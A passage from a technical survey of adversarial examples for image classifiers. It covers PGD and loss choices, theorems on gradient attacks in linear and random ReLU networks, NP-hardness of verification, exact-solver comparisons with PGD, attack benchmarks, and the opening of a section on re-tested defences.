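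This evidence carries over to PGD only in part. To find the smallest change, Carlini and Wagner minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times the objective. They attribute the poor results of cross-entropy to that constant, because the cross-entropy gradient was so small near the original image, and so much larger near an adversarial example, that no single $c$ suited the whole search. PGD with sign steps has no such constant, and multiplying the gradient by a million leaves its sign unchanged. But PGD can still fail if the gradient is small enough to round to zero. If the true class leads all the others by 110 points, the other classes' probabilities are around $10^{-48}$, too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. The gradient then rounds to zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack doesn't move.

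The margin loss doesn't always find more errors than cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both losses on networks that they had trained to resist the cross-entropy version. On MNIST, with 40 steps, accuracy was 93.2% under cross-entropy and 94.0% under the margin loss. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps on the margin loss. Cross-entropy was slightly the stronger attack in both cases. The margin loss is highest at a misclassified input whenever the ball contains one, but a gradient search may still have more trouble reaching that maximum. Since each loss can expose errors that the other misses, a careful evaluator runs both. AutoAttack, a later test suite, includes an adaptive-step form of PGD for each kind of loss.

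## What has been proved about when gradient steps succeed

Gradient steps can fail to reach the worst perturbation when the loss is curved. A linear classifier's score is not curved, so one step is provably the best possible attack. For neural networks, the proofs cover special cases, and most of them work by showing that the network is almost linear near the input.

### Linear classifiers

Take two classes and a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the classifier answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The attacker has an input with a positive score and wants to push it below zero. For every $\delta$ in the ℓ∞ ball,

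$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\ge\; -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Both inequalities become equalities at $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score can therefore fall by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and a single sign step achieves this maximum.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the score is 0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the perturbation $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ lowers the score by 0.35, to −0.15, and the classifier errs. If the score were 0.4, the same step would lower it only to 0.05, and the classifier would still be correct. No other allowed perturbation lowers a linear classifier's score further, so if this step fails, the classifier is provably robust to all allowed perturbations of that input.

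Limits on pixel values don't change this, because they also apply to each coordinate separately. With more than two classes, however, the best step towards a wrong class $j$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j - w_y)$. This step depends on $j$, so a single untargeted step may miss an error.

### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples mainly because the sum of absolute weights grows with the number of inputs. This linear explanation does not depend on the earlier speculation by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered through the input space, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. Engineers choose components such as the ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z)$, because nearly linear networks are easy to train. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, near-linearity also makes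 these networks easy to attack.

Some of the evidence fits the linear explanation well. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the sign direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Linearity also accounts for transfer, where an example made for one model fools another, since models that learn similar weights can be fooled by steps in similar directions. On digits that fooled both a deep network and a linear softmax classifier, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points, agreed on 54.3% of the digits that fooled them both. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity didn't explain every shared mistake.

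Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between the perturbation's effect and the score stays the same. They enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell the digits apart at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, so having fifty times as many dimensions gave the attacker almost no advantage.

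The two arguments make different assumptions about $w \cdot x$. Suppose the $n$ weights have size $m$ and the $n$ pixels have size $a$, so the attack can change the score by $\varepsilon mn$. If the signs of the products $w_i x_i$ mostly agree, as they do when the useful signal grows with the image, the score grows like $amn$ and the ratio of the attack's change to the score stays at $\varepsilon / a$. If the signs are unrelated, most of the products cancel, the score grows only like $am\sqrt{n}$, and the ratio grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}/a$. High dimension therefore helps the attacker when the score is small compared with what the weights could produce.

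Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black or white, depending on the class. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class ignores the left half, so an attacker who follows its gradient turns the right half from black to grey and then to white, which changes the image's true class. Linearity alone is evidently not enough to produce adversarial examples. They argue that adversarial examples arise because a decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data, without harming ordinary accuracy.

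*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds two objections from experiments on networks. Some adversarial examples violate the classifier's local linearity, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### Random networks

The cancellation argument holds for networks with random weights, including networks at the start of training, because the weights bear no relation to the input. Suppose the input $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so that its $d$ coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the weights are Gaussian, scaled to keep signals at about the same size from layer to layer. With high probability, the output $f(x)$ is then at most a modest constant in size, and the gradient's length is at least some constant. If $f$ were exactly linear, a step of length $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$ along the gradient, in the direction that moves $f$ toward zero,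 would bring it to zero, and a slightly longer step would flip its sign. That step length is roughly constant, whereas the input's length grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3072$, so its length is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, and a step of length 1 is less than 2% of that.

The difficulty is to show that the network stays close enough to linear over that distance. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, found a short route for networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They need only show that the gradient doesn't become small nearby:

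- At any given input, a ReLU network multiplies the input by its weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero.
- Within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ of $x$, only about $\log d$ clearly active units in each layer switch off.
- Because each layer is so much narrower than the last, the columns that remain keep the gradient's length above some constant $c$.
- Following the gradient for a distance $r$ therefore changes the output by at least $cr$. The output is at most $\sqrt{\log d}$ with high probability, so a distance of $\sqrt{\log d}/c$ is enough to flip its sign.

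This argument covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and ordinary gradient descent if its steps are small enough. Earlier proofs derived adversarial examples from the distribution of inputs, so they applied to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham's result depends on the network instead and holds for any distribution of inputs. It therefore covers tasks for which some other classifier would be robust. Human vision suggests that classifying photographs is one of these tasks.

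Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough in a random network with one hidden layer. For smooth activations, the matrix of second derivatives has a norm of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the input dimension. With $d = 10{,}000$, a step of length 1 then changes the gradient by only about 1%. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so they bounded the change in the gradient directly. They describe the result as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis, which is fair for these networks.

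*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to networks with any fixed number of layers. In the table, $d$ is the input dimension and "size" is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

| Theorem | Random network | Condition on widths | Attack | Size, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the last | gradient flow | $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, times logarithms |
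| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth activation, one hidden layer | less than exponential in $d$ | one gradient step | $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | above about $d \log^2 d$, well below $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | one gradient step | $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step | $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ |

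All of these theorems apply to an input fixed before the weights are drawn, and they hold with high probability over that draw. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for two-layer networks with a wider range of activations, using a perturbation whose size relative to the input tends to zero.

The steps in the table follow the gradient itself, but the near-linearity in Bubeck and colleagues' proof also covers sign steps. If the gradient has length 1 and roughly Gaussian entries, the absolute values of those entries add up to about $0.8\sqrt{d}$. A sign step then brings an output of size 1 to zero by moving every coordinate about $1.25/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.023 for $d = 3072$.

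Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, and a constant function has no adversarial examples. Their proof also requires impractically wide layers. The narrowest must have at least $(C\ell \log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, times a factor for the failure probability, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest width and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Even with $C = 1$, a network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units would need about $10^{201}$ units in its narrowest layer. The theorem describes a limit, which real networks may approach at much smaller widths than the proof requires.

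### Training that leads to non-robust networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, describe a setting in which training doesn't remove the problem seen in random networks. Their data are $m$ nearly orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, each with one of two labels, and their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs.

A robust network exists for such data. It has one unit for each training input, with weights proportional to that input and a bias that makes the unit output zero on all the others. If $|x_i \cdot x_j|$ is at most $cd$ for any two inputs, then flipping the network's answer requires an ℓ2 perturbation longer than $(1-c)\sqrt{d}/4$. The $\sqrt{d}$ growth rate is the best possible, since any two inputs are at most $2\sqrt{d}$ apart.

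Gradient training goes elsewhere. Earlier work had shown that once gradient flow on the logistic loss fits all the training data, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a particular problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is vulnerable to one perturbation, computed from the data alone:

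$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \|z\|_2 = O\big(\sqrt{d/m}\big)$$

Here each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1, each class makes up a fixed share of the data, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example subtracts a small multiple of every positive training input and adds a small multiple of every negative one. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal and $m$ is proportional to $d$, the length of $z$ stays bounded as $d$ grows. Quadrupling the dimension then doubles the robust network's guaranteed radius but leaves the bound on the length of $z$ unchanged.

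For a linear classifier, the smallest weights with a fixed margin are also the most robust in the ℓ2 norm. With a hidden layer, small weights no longer imply a large distance to the decision boundary. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, if training fits the data. It also offers an explanation for transfer, since the same $z$ works on every network that training could reach. It doesn't show that PGD finds $z$, because the attack comes from a formula and gradient steps are used only to train the network.

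The theorem's main restriction is on the amount of data. It requires $m \le (d+1)/(3(M+1))$, where $M$ is the largest overlap between two inputs, so $m can never exceed about a third of $d$. MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, is far over this limit. Vardi and colleagues relax the condition so that it limits only the number of examples exactly at the margin, and they report experiments in which the same perturbation changed almost all labels in datasets much larger than $d$. Two papers from 2023 continue this line of theory. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* covers data confined to such subspaces, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* covers the tension between generalisation and robustness.

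### Why deciding whether one exists is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a ball is NP-complete in general, even though all these theorems make attacks look easy. This means anyone can check a proposed example quickly, but a fast method for finding one or ruling it out in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

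Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that a more general problem is hard, that of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three items that are variables or their negations, and the puzzle is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true item. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and a clause's items have values $q_1, q_2, q_3$, then a ReLU can compute $\max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$, which is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.

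Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to rule those out. The component that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose fails at $x = \tfrac12$, where both of its terms are zero and the constraint holds. The repair is easy, because $\min(x, 1-x) = x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ is zero only at 0 and 1. It also allows a version that fits the definition of an untargeted attack. For a formula whose clauses each contain three different variables, let

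$$f(x) = \tfrac12 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3) - \sum_j \min(x_j,\, 1 - x_j)$$

The attack starts from the input with every $x_j = \tfrac12$, where $f$ is negative, and succeeds if it makes $f$ positive. Let $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$ in the ℓ∞ norm, so the ball is the whole cube from 0 to 1. If an assignment satisfies the formula, both sums are zero there and $f = \tfrac12$. If no assignment does, let $x$ be any point in the cube and $t$ the value of the second sum at $x$. Some clause is false at the corner nearest to $x$, so its three items add up to at most $t$ at $x$, and its term in the first sum is at least $1 - t$. The two sums together are then at least 1, so $f \le -\tfrac12$ everywhere in the ball. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

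This network has only one hidden layer. At a corner that satisfies all but one clause, $f = -\tfrac12$ and no small step increases $f$, so gradient ascent can get stuck there even when a solution exists at another corner.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) likewise proves that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and for simple constraints. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a step missing from the proof that the problem is in NP, a bound on how long a solution can be when written out.

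Even approximating the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) studies methods that guarantee a radius containing no adversarial example. It proves that, for the ℓ1 norm and a network with $n$ neurons, no polynomial-time method can always guarantee a radius within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ of the true minimum distance unless P = NP. Here $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2.

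### Why both kinds of theorem can be true

The success theorems hold for most networks with randomly drawn weights. They are compatible with the hardness theorems, which concern the worst-case network, because a method can work on almost every random network and still fail on one that encodes a difficult formula.

An attacker can show that an adversarial example exists by presenting one, which anyone can check by running the network once, but showing that none exists requires accounting for every point in the ball, and no general short proof is known. For example, on a network with 300 ReLUs, Katz and colleagues' solver found adversarial examples around one input in at most four minutes but needed about four hours to rule them out around another.

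The common summary "finding is easy, proving is hard" describes ordinary undefended networks well, because their adversarial examples are plentiful. It isn't a theorem about all networks, since finding an adversarial example for the 3-SAT network above means solving the formula. It is least reliable for robust models, whose remaining adversarial examples may be few and hard to reach. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that gradient-based attacks often stop at suboptimal solutions and so make models look more robust than they are.

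### How much carries over to trained deep networks

Vardi and colleagues point out that trained networks are not random, so a property of random weights may disappear during training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour their proof depends on. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd digits from even ones. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found adversarial examples at an ℓ2 distance of a few units, compared with an input length of 28. This fits the theory's prediction of a small distance, but it can't show that near-linearity is the cause.

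More recent work on deep networks relies on measurement. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call the origin of adversarial examples mysterious. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072 input dimensions, while the estimates for natural images of one class were 10 to 20. They argue that a set with such a high dimension must pass close to every image. Across 18 networks, they found that those with higher-dimensional sets had lower robust accuracy.

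Their supporting calculation uses a random point in place of a real image and an ellipsoid in place of a real class. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance from the point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. But $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ is about four times the ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation allowed at the usual $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so this calculation alone doesn't explain errors at that $\varepsilon$.

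The proofs are weakest for networks trained to resist attacks. Bubeck and colleagues note that such training can make a network fairly robust to a single gradient step but still vulnerable to several, and that explaining this remains a challenge for theory. If the network were nearly linear across the whole ball, one step would work about as well as several.

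## Measurements of how close PGD comes to the worst case

Researchers can learn little from the theorems about networks trained to resist attacks, so they have had to measure how well PGD does on these networks. One way is to compare it with other gradient attacks. This works on a network of any size, but all the attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. The other is to compare it with an exact solver, which misses none but finishes only on small or specially trained networks.

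### A hundred thousand starts per image

Mądry and colleagues first tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. For five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball and ran it from each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, without outliers. This was true of both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD attacks, although the losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

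The runs' final points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be expected to be, and the angles were close to 90°, as they would be for unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions. Along the line between two final points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there would have predicted that they lower the loss.

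PGD therefore seems to find many separate maxima with similar loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly higher maxima. They added that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may still exist, but their experiments suggest that these are hard to reach with first-order methods.

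This caveat matters even after 100,000 random starts. If none of them leads to a higher peak, one can be 95% confident that the starting points that would lead to one fill less than 0.003% of the ball. But a region with so little volume can still extend across most of the ball in every direction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a cube 90% as wide as the ball contains only about $10^{-36}$ of its volume, and random starts would almost certainly miss it.

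Two perturbed versions of the same digit can also have similar losses but get different labels, because a small difference in loss can change the label near the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues ran several searches on their PGD-trained MNIST network. The weakest (40 steps from one start) caused the network to misclassify 5.6% of the digits, on top of the 1.2% it misclassified without any attack. The strongest (100 steps from each of 20 starts) raised that 5.6% to 9.5%, so the weakest search missed about two in five of the digits on which the strongest succeeded.

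### Exact answers on small networks

The conjecture compares PGD with other first-order attacks, so it could be true even if PGD often missed the worst case. Finding the worst case takes a different kind of search. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the question of whether a ball contains an adversarial example into a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input $s$ and output $r$, and $s$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ for every allowed perturbation. Then $r = \max(0, s)$ is equivalent to

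$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge s, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le s - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $r = s$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $r = 0$. The rest of the network is linear, and so are the limits of the ℓ∞ ball. Given enough time, a solver either finds an allowed input that the network misclassifies or proves that none exists.

Deciding this is NP-complete in general, but many ReLUs can't switch on or off within a small ball, so they need no 0–1 variable. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image could switch at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and for more than 95% of the images it didn't have to split the problem into cases.

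For five MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether the $\varepsilon$ ball around each of the 10,000 test images contains an adversarial example. Four have the same convolutional architecture, each trained for its own $\varepsilon$ by a method that lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The fifth is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on PGD attacks. The denominator in the last column is the number of images that the network classifies correctly when unperturbed but that have an adversarial example in the ball.

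| Network | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected, PGD-trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

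PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and by almost ten at 0.4. The network tested at 0.4 is an extreme case, since it misclassifies a quarter of the digits without an attack and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would allow an attacker to turn every image grey. But PGD also missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images at 0.3, the $\varepsilon$ that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST.

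Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD misses, using one random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest adversarial example was much nearer than $\varepsilon$, and its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached $\varepsilon$. Their explanation is that when adversarial examples exist only near the edge of the ball, gradient ascent should reach one from a smaller share of starting points. If that share is 10%, 20 random starts succeed with a probability of 88%. If it is 0.01%, they succeed with a probability of 0.2%. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its closest adversarial examples lie just inside the ball. The network would then appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it isn't.

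### How far gradient attacks overshoot the minimum distance

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the closest adversarial example instead of the error at a fixed $\varepsilon$. They used Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' exact solver, on a fully connected MNIST network with three layers, fewer than 100 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. They tested Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, so their results don't include an error rate for PGD. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the attack and then used Reluplex to search for a closer adversarial example, to a precision of 0.001.

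On the ordinary network, the solver finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a version trained on PGD attacks, the solver finished 81 searches, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. The average improvement over the attack was 11.6% on both networks, but in many cases it was 30 or 40%. This evidence is limited because the searches that the solver finished may not be typical.

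These distances can be compared with the results of Tjeng and colleagues. If an attack finds an adversarial example at 0.211 and the closest one is at 0.193, the attack gives the wrong result at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but the right one at 0.1 or 0.3. An overshoot of about a tenth therefore matters mainly for images whose closest adversarial example is just inside the ball, which are also the images PGD tends to miss.

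The largest overshoots occurred when the gradient initially led away from the closest adversarial example. An image that caused this problem for one wrong label often caused it for others too. Taking a small step towards the closest example before starting the descent solved the problem, but an attacker would already need to know that example. Random steps didn't help much. Adding randomness to a gradient search therefore won't always correct its direction, though PGD's restarts may still help because they can begin anywhere in the ball.

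Carlini and colleagues took the 12% figure as support for the idea that first-order attacks are universal. It is better evidence for the weaker claim that gradient attacks usually come close to the minimum on a very small network. They also found that training on PGD attacks raised that network's average true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165 across the 35 searches that finished for both versions. The training therefore did more than hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks, although the minimum distance shrank in seven of the 35 cases.

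### Bounds from both sides

When an exact solver can't settle every image, the share it proves robust, called certified accuracy, is still a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the gap between the two is the share of images that were neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

Tjeng and colleagues found a wide gap for an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, trained with a different kind of provable bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its robust accuracy is between 69.2% and 85.6%, because the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on about a sixth of the images. After they set many of the smallest weights to zero, including 80% of those in the first layer, the range narrowed to between 81.7% and 85.0%, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. If the original network behaves like the pruned one, most of its undecided images are robust,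 and its true robust accuracy is closer to 85.6% than to 69.2%.

The narrow gap comes from a much larger network, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, its robust accuracy is between 22.4% and 22.7%. PGD gave 23.5%, an overestimate of about one percentage point. But this network classifies only 27% of the original photographs correctly. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under PGD, but had no useful lower bound on its robust accuracy.

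How easily a solver can verify a network seems to depend at least as much on how the network was trained as on its size. Tjeng and colleagues also trained the convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs on PGD attacks. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 546 of its ReLUs could switch between active and inactive, compared with 121 in the version trained with a provable bound. Verification took an average of 136 seconds per image, up from 3.5, and the solver could only narrow the error to between 4.21% and 7.21%.

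Faster verification methods use approximations, so they can fail to certify an image that is robust. On small ordinary MNIST networks, the largest ℓ∞ distance that such methods could guarantee was less than half the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack may therefore come from weak proofs, a weak attack or both.

### When more steps can't help

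The exact worst case is usually unknown for large networks, and researchers have long recommended running PGD for 1,000 steps or more. But Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks on defended networks took a median of only two or three steps, about the same as on the undefended network mentioned earlier. Most of the computation therefore goes into images on which PGD never succeeds.

On these images, PGD often enters a cycle. Stopping the run there can't change its result, but only if the step size is fixed and both the update and the network are deterministic. If the step size shrinks over time, the next point also depends on the number of steps taken. With momentum, it depends on earlier gradients, and with a randomised network, the same image can produce a different gradient the second time. In all these cases, a run can return to an earlier point and then go somewhere new.

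A fixed step size also makes cycles more likely. If PGD starts at zero and moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon/4$ per step, each coordinate of the perturbation can take only nine values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so a run that never ends must eventually revisit a point. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which allows $9^{3072}$ perturbations, so the finite number of points doesn't by itself explain why cycles appear within 1,000 steps. Doldo and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent often moves toward a maximum outside the ball, and that projection repeatedly returns it to the same few points on the boundary.

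Cycle detection was tested on 12 defended networks, with a limit of 1,000 steps. It reduced the number of steps by 42 to 92% on five ImageNet networks and by 46 to 96% on three CIFAR-10 networks. On four networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it saved more than 95% of the steps on two and less than 2% on the other two, where cycles rarely appeared within the limit. The measured robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection in every case.

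If PGD cycles without succeeding, it may still succeed from another starting point or with another step size. In the earlier two-pixel example, PGD cycled between two points on either side of a better one. Doldo and colleagues therefore also tried restarting from a new random point whenever PGD cycled, with 500 steps in total. On seven CIFAR networks, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points, much less than restarts had on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The starting point seems to matter little for these CIFAR networks.

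Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete PGD runs on a much smaller scale, using one small network with two convolutional layers, trained in three ways, and 3,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing for each version. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two adversarially trained versions had similar average losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies, 73.0% and 75.3%. Durgule compares those losses with the robust accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which were 8% and 68%, so the comparison doesn't show that average loss hides a large difference in robustness.

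### Comparisons with other attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, giving each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks and the better ones on four ImageNet networks. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks had found as the best known answer. They then scored each attack by

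$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the network's ordinary accuracy, $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$, and $A^*$ is the same area for the best known answers. Both areas are measured from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the best known answers make the network misclassify every image. An attack that matches all the best known answers scores 100%.

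On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, two versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. APGD is a form of PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks when progress stalls. The basic iterative method scored 94.6%, PGD came fourth, and FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack with a fixed step size came first under any of the norms. These results suggest that adapting the step size brings a modest gain over plain PGD, so they fit the universality conjecture fairly well for the networks tested.

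Differences between implementations of one attack were sometimes much larger. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. Such differences may help explain a result that seems to contradict AttackBench. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD often beat APGD, in one case lowering a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy to 45.0%, compared with 56.5% for APGD. They used an existing APGD implementation without tuning it. They report that changing the loss made little difference, so the loss alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Even so, the gap is more likely to reflect settings or code than a general advantage of a fixed step.

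They also compared PGD with published results from the AutoAttack suite of complementary attacks. PGD's robust accuracy was within one percentage point of AutoAttack's on all but one of the ImageNet networks, within three points on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100. PGD can do much worse on defences that interfere with its gradients, which the next section covers.

AutoAttack doesn't always find the worst case either. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles from a pool of attacks designed to find the smallest successful perturbation. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per additional pass through the network. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 passes because running them longer rarely helped. On 13 defended networks not used to build them, the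 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 under the ℓ∞ norm and on 12 under ℓ2.

Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack for leaving an unknown gap to the worst case. Their own method, like AttackBench, measures the gap to the best result from a pool of attacks, and the worst case may be lower. If an image has an adversarial example that no attack in the pool can find, both methods score every attack as if the example didn't exist. A score of 97.6% therefore doesn't mean that APGD comes within 2.4% of the exact worst case.

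### From small networks to large ones

Only an exact check can find an adversarial example that every attack misses, and the networks with complete exact results are tiny by current standards. The largest in Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST experiments had 4,804 ReLUs, and the one trained on PGD attacks had 400. Results on such small networks can't establish whether PGD's search gets easier or harder in larger networks, which may have smoother losses or more peaks.

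They may also be unusually favourable cases for PGD. A solver finishes quickly when few ReLUs can switch within the ball. The network is then closer to linear there, and gradient steps work best on nearly linear functions. But PGD can still fail when few ReLUs can switch. In the network trained for $\varepsilon = 0.4$, only about 172 of the 4,804 ReLUs could switch, yet PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images.

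Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where a solver can detect the failure. Even if they are right, passing the small test doesn't guarantee success on a larger network. The 12% overshoot they measured applies only to their network and the ten digits they tested, so nobody can use it to correct PGD's results on an ImageNet model.

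## Re-tests of defences that seemed to resist PGD

Exact solvers can't handle networks of practical size, so when such a network seems to resist PGD, the main way to check is to run a stronger attack. Since 2018, researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences this way and found that most of the accuracies they checked were too high. A frequent cause was gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist inside the ball but the input gradients are useless for finding them.

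### Three causes of gradient masking

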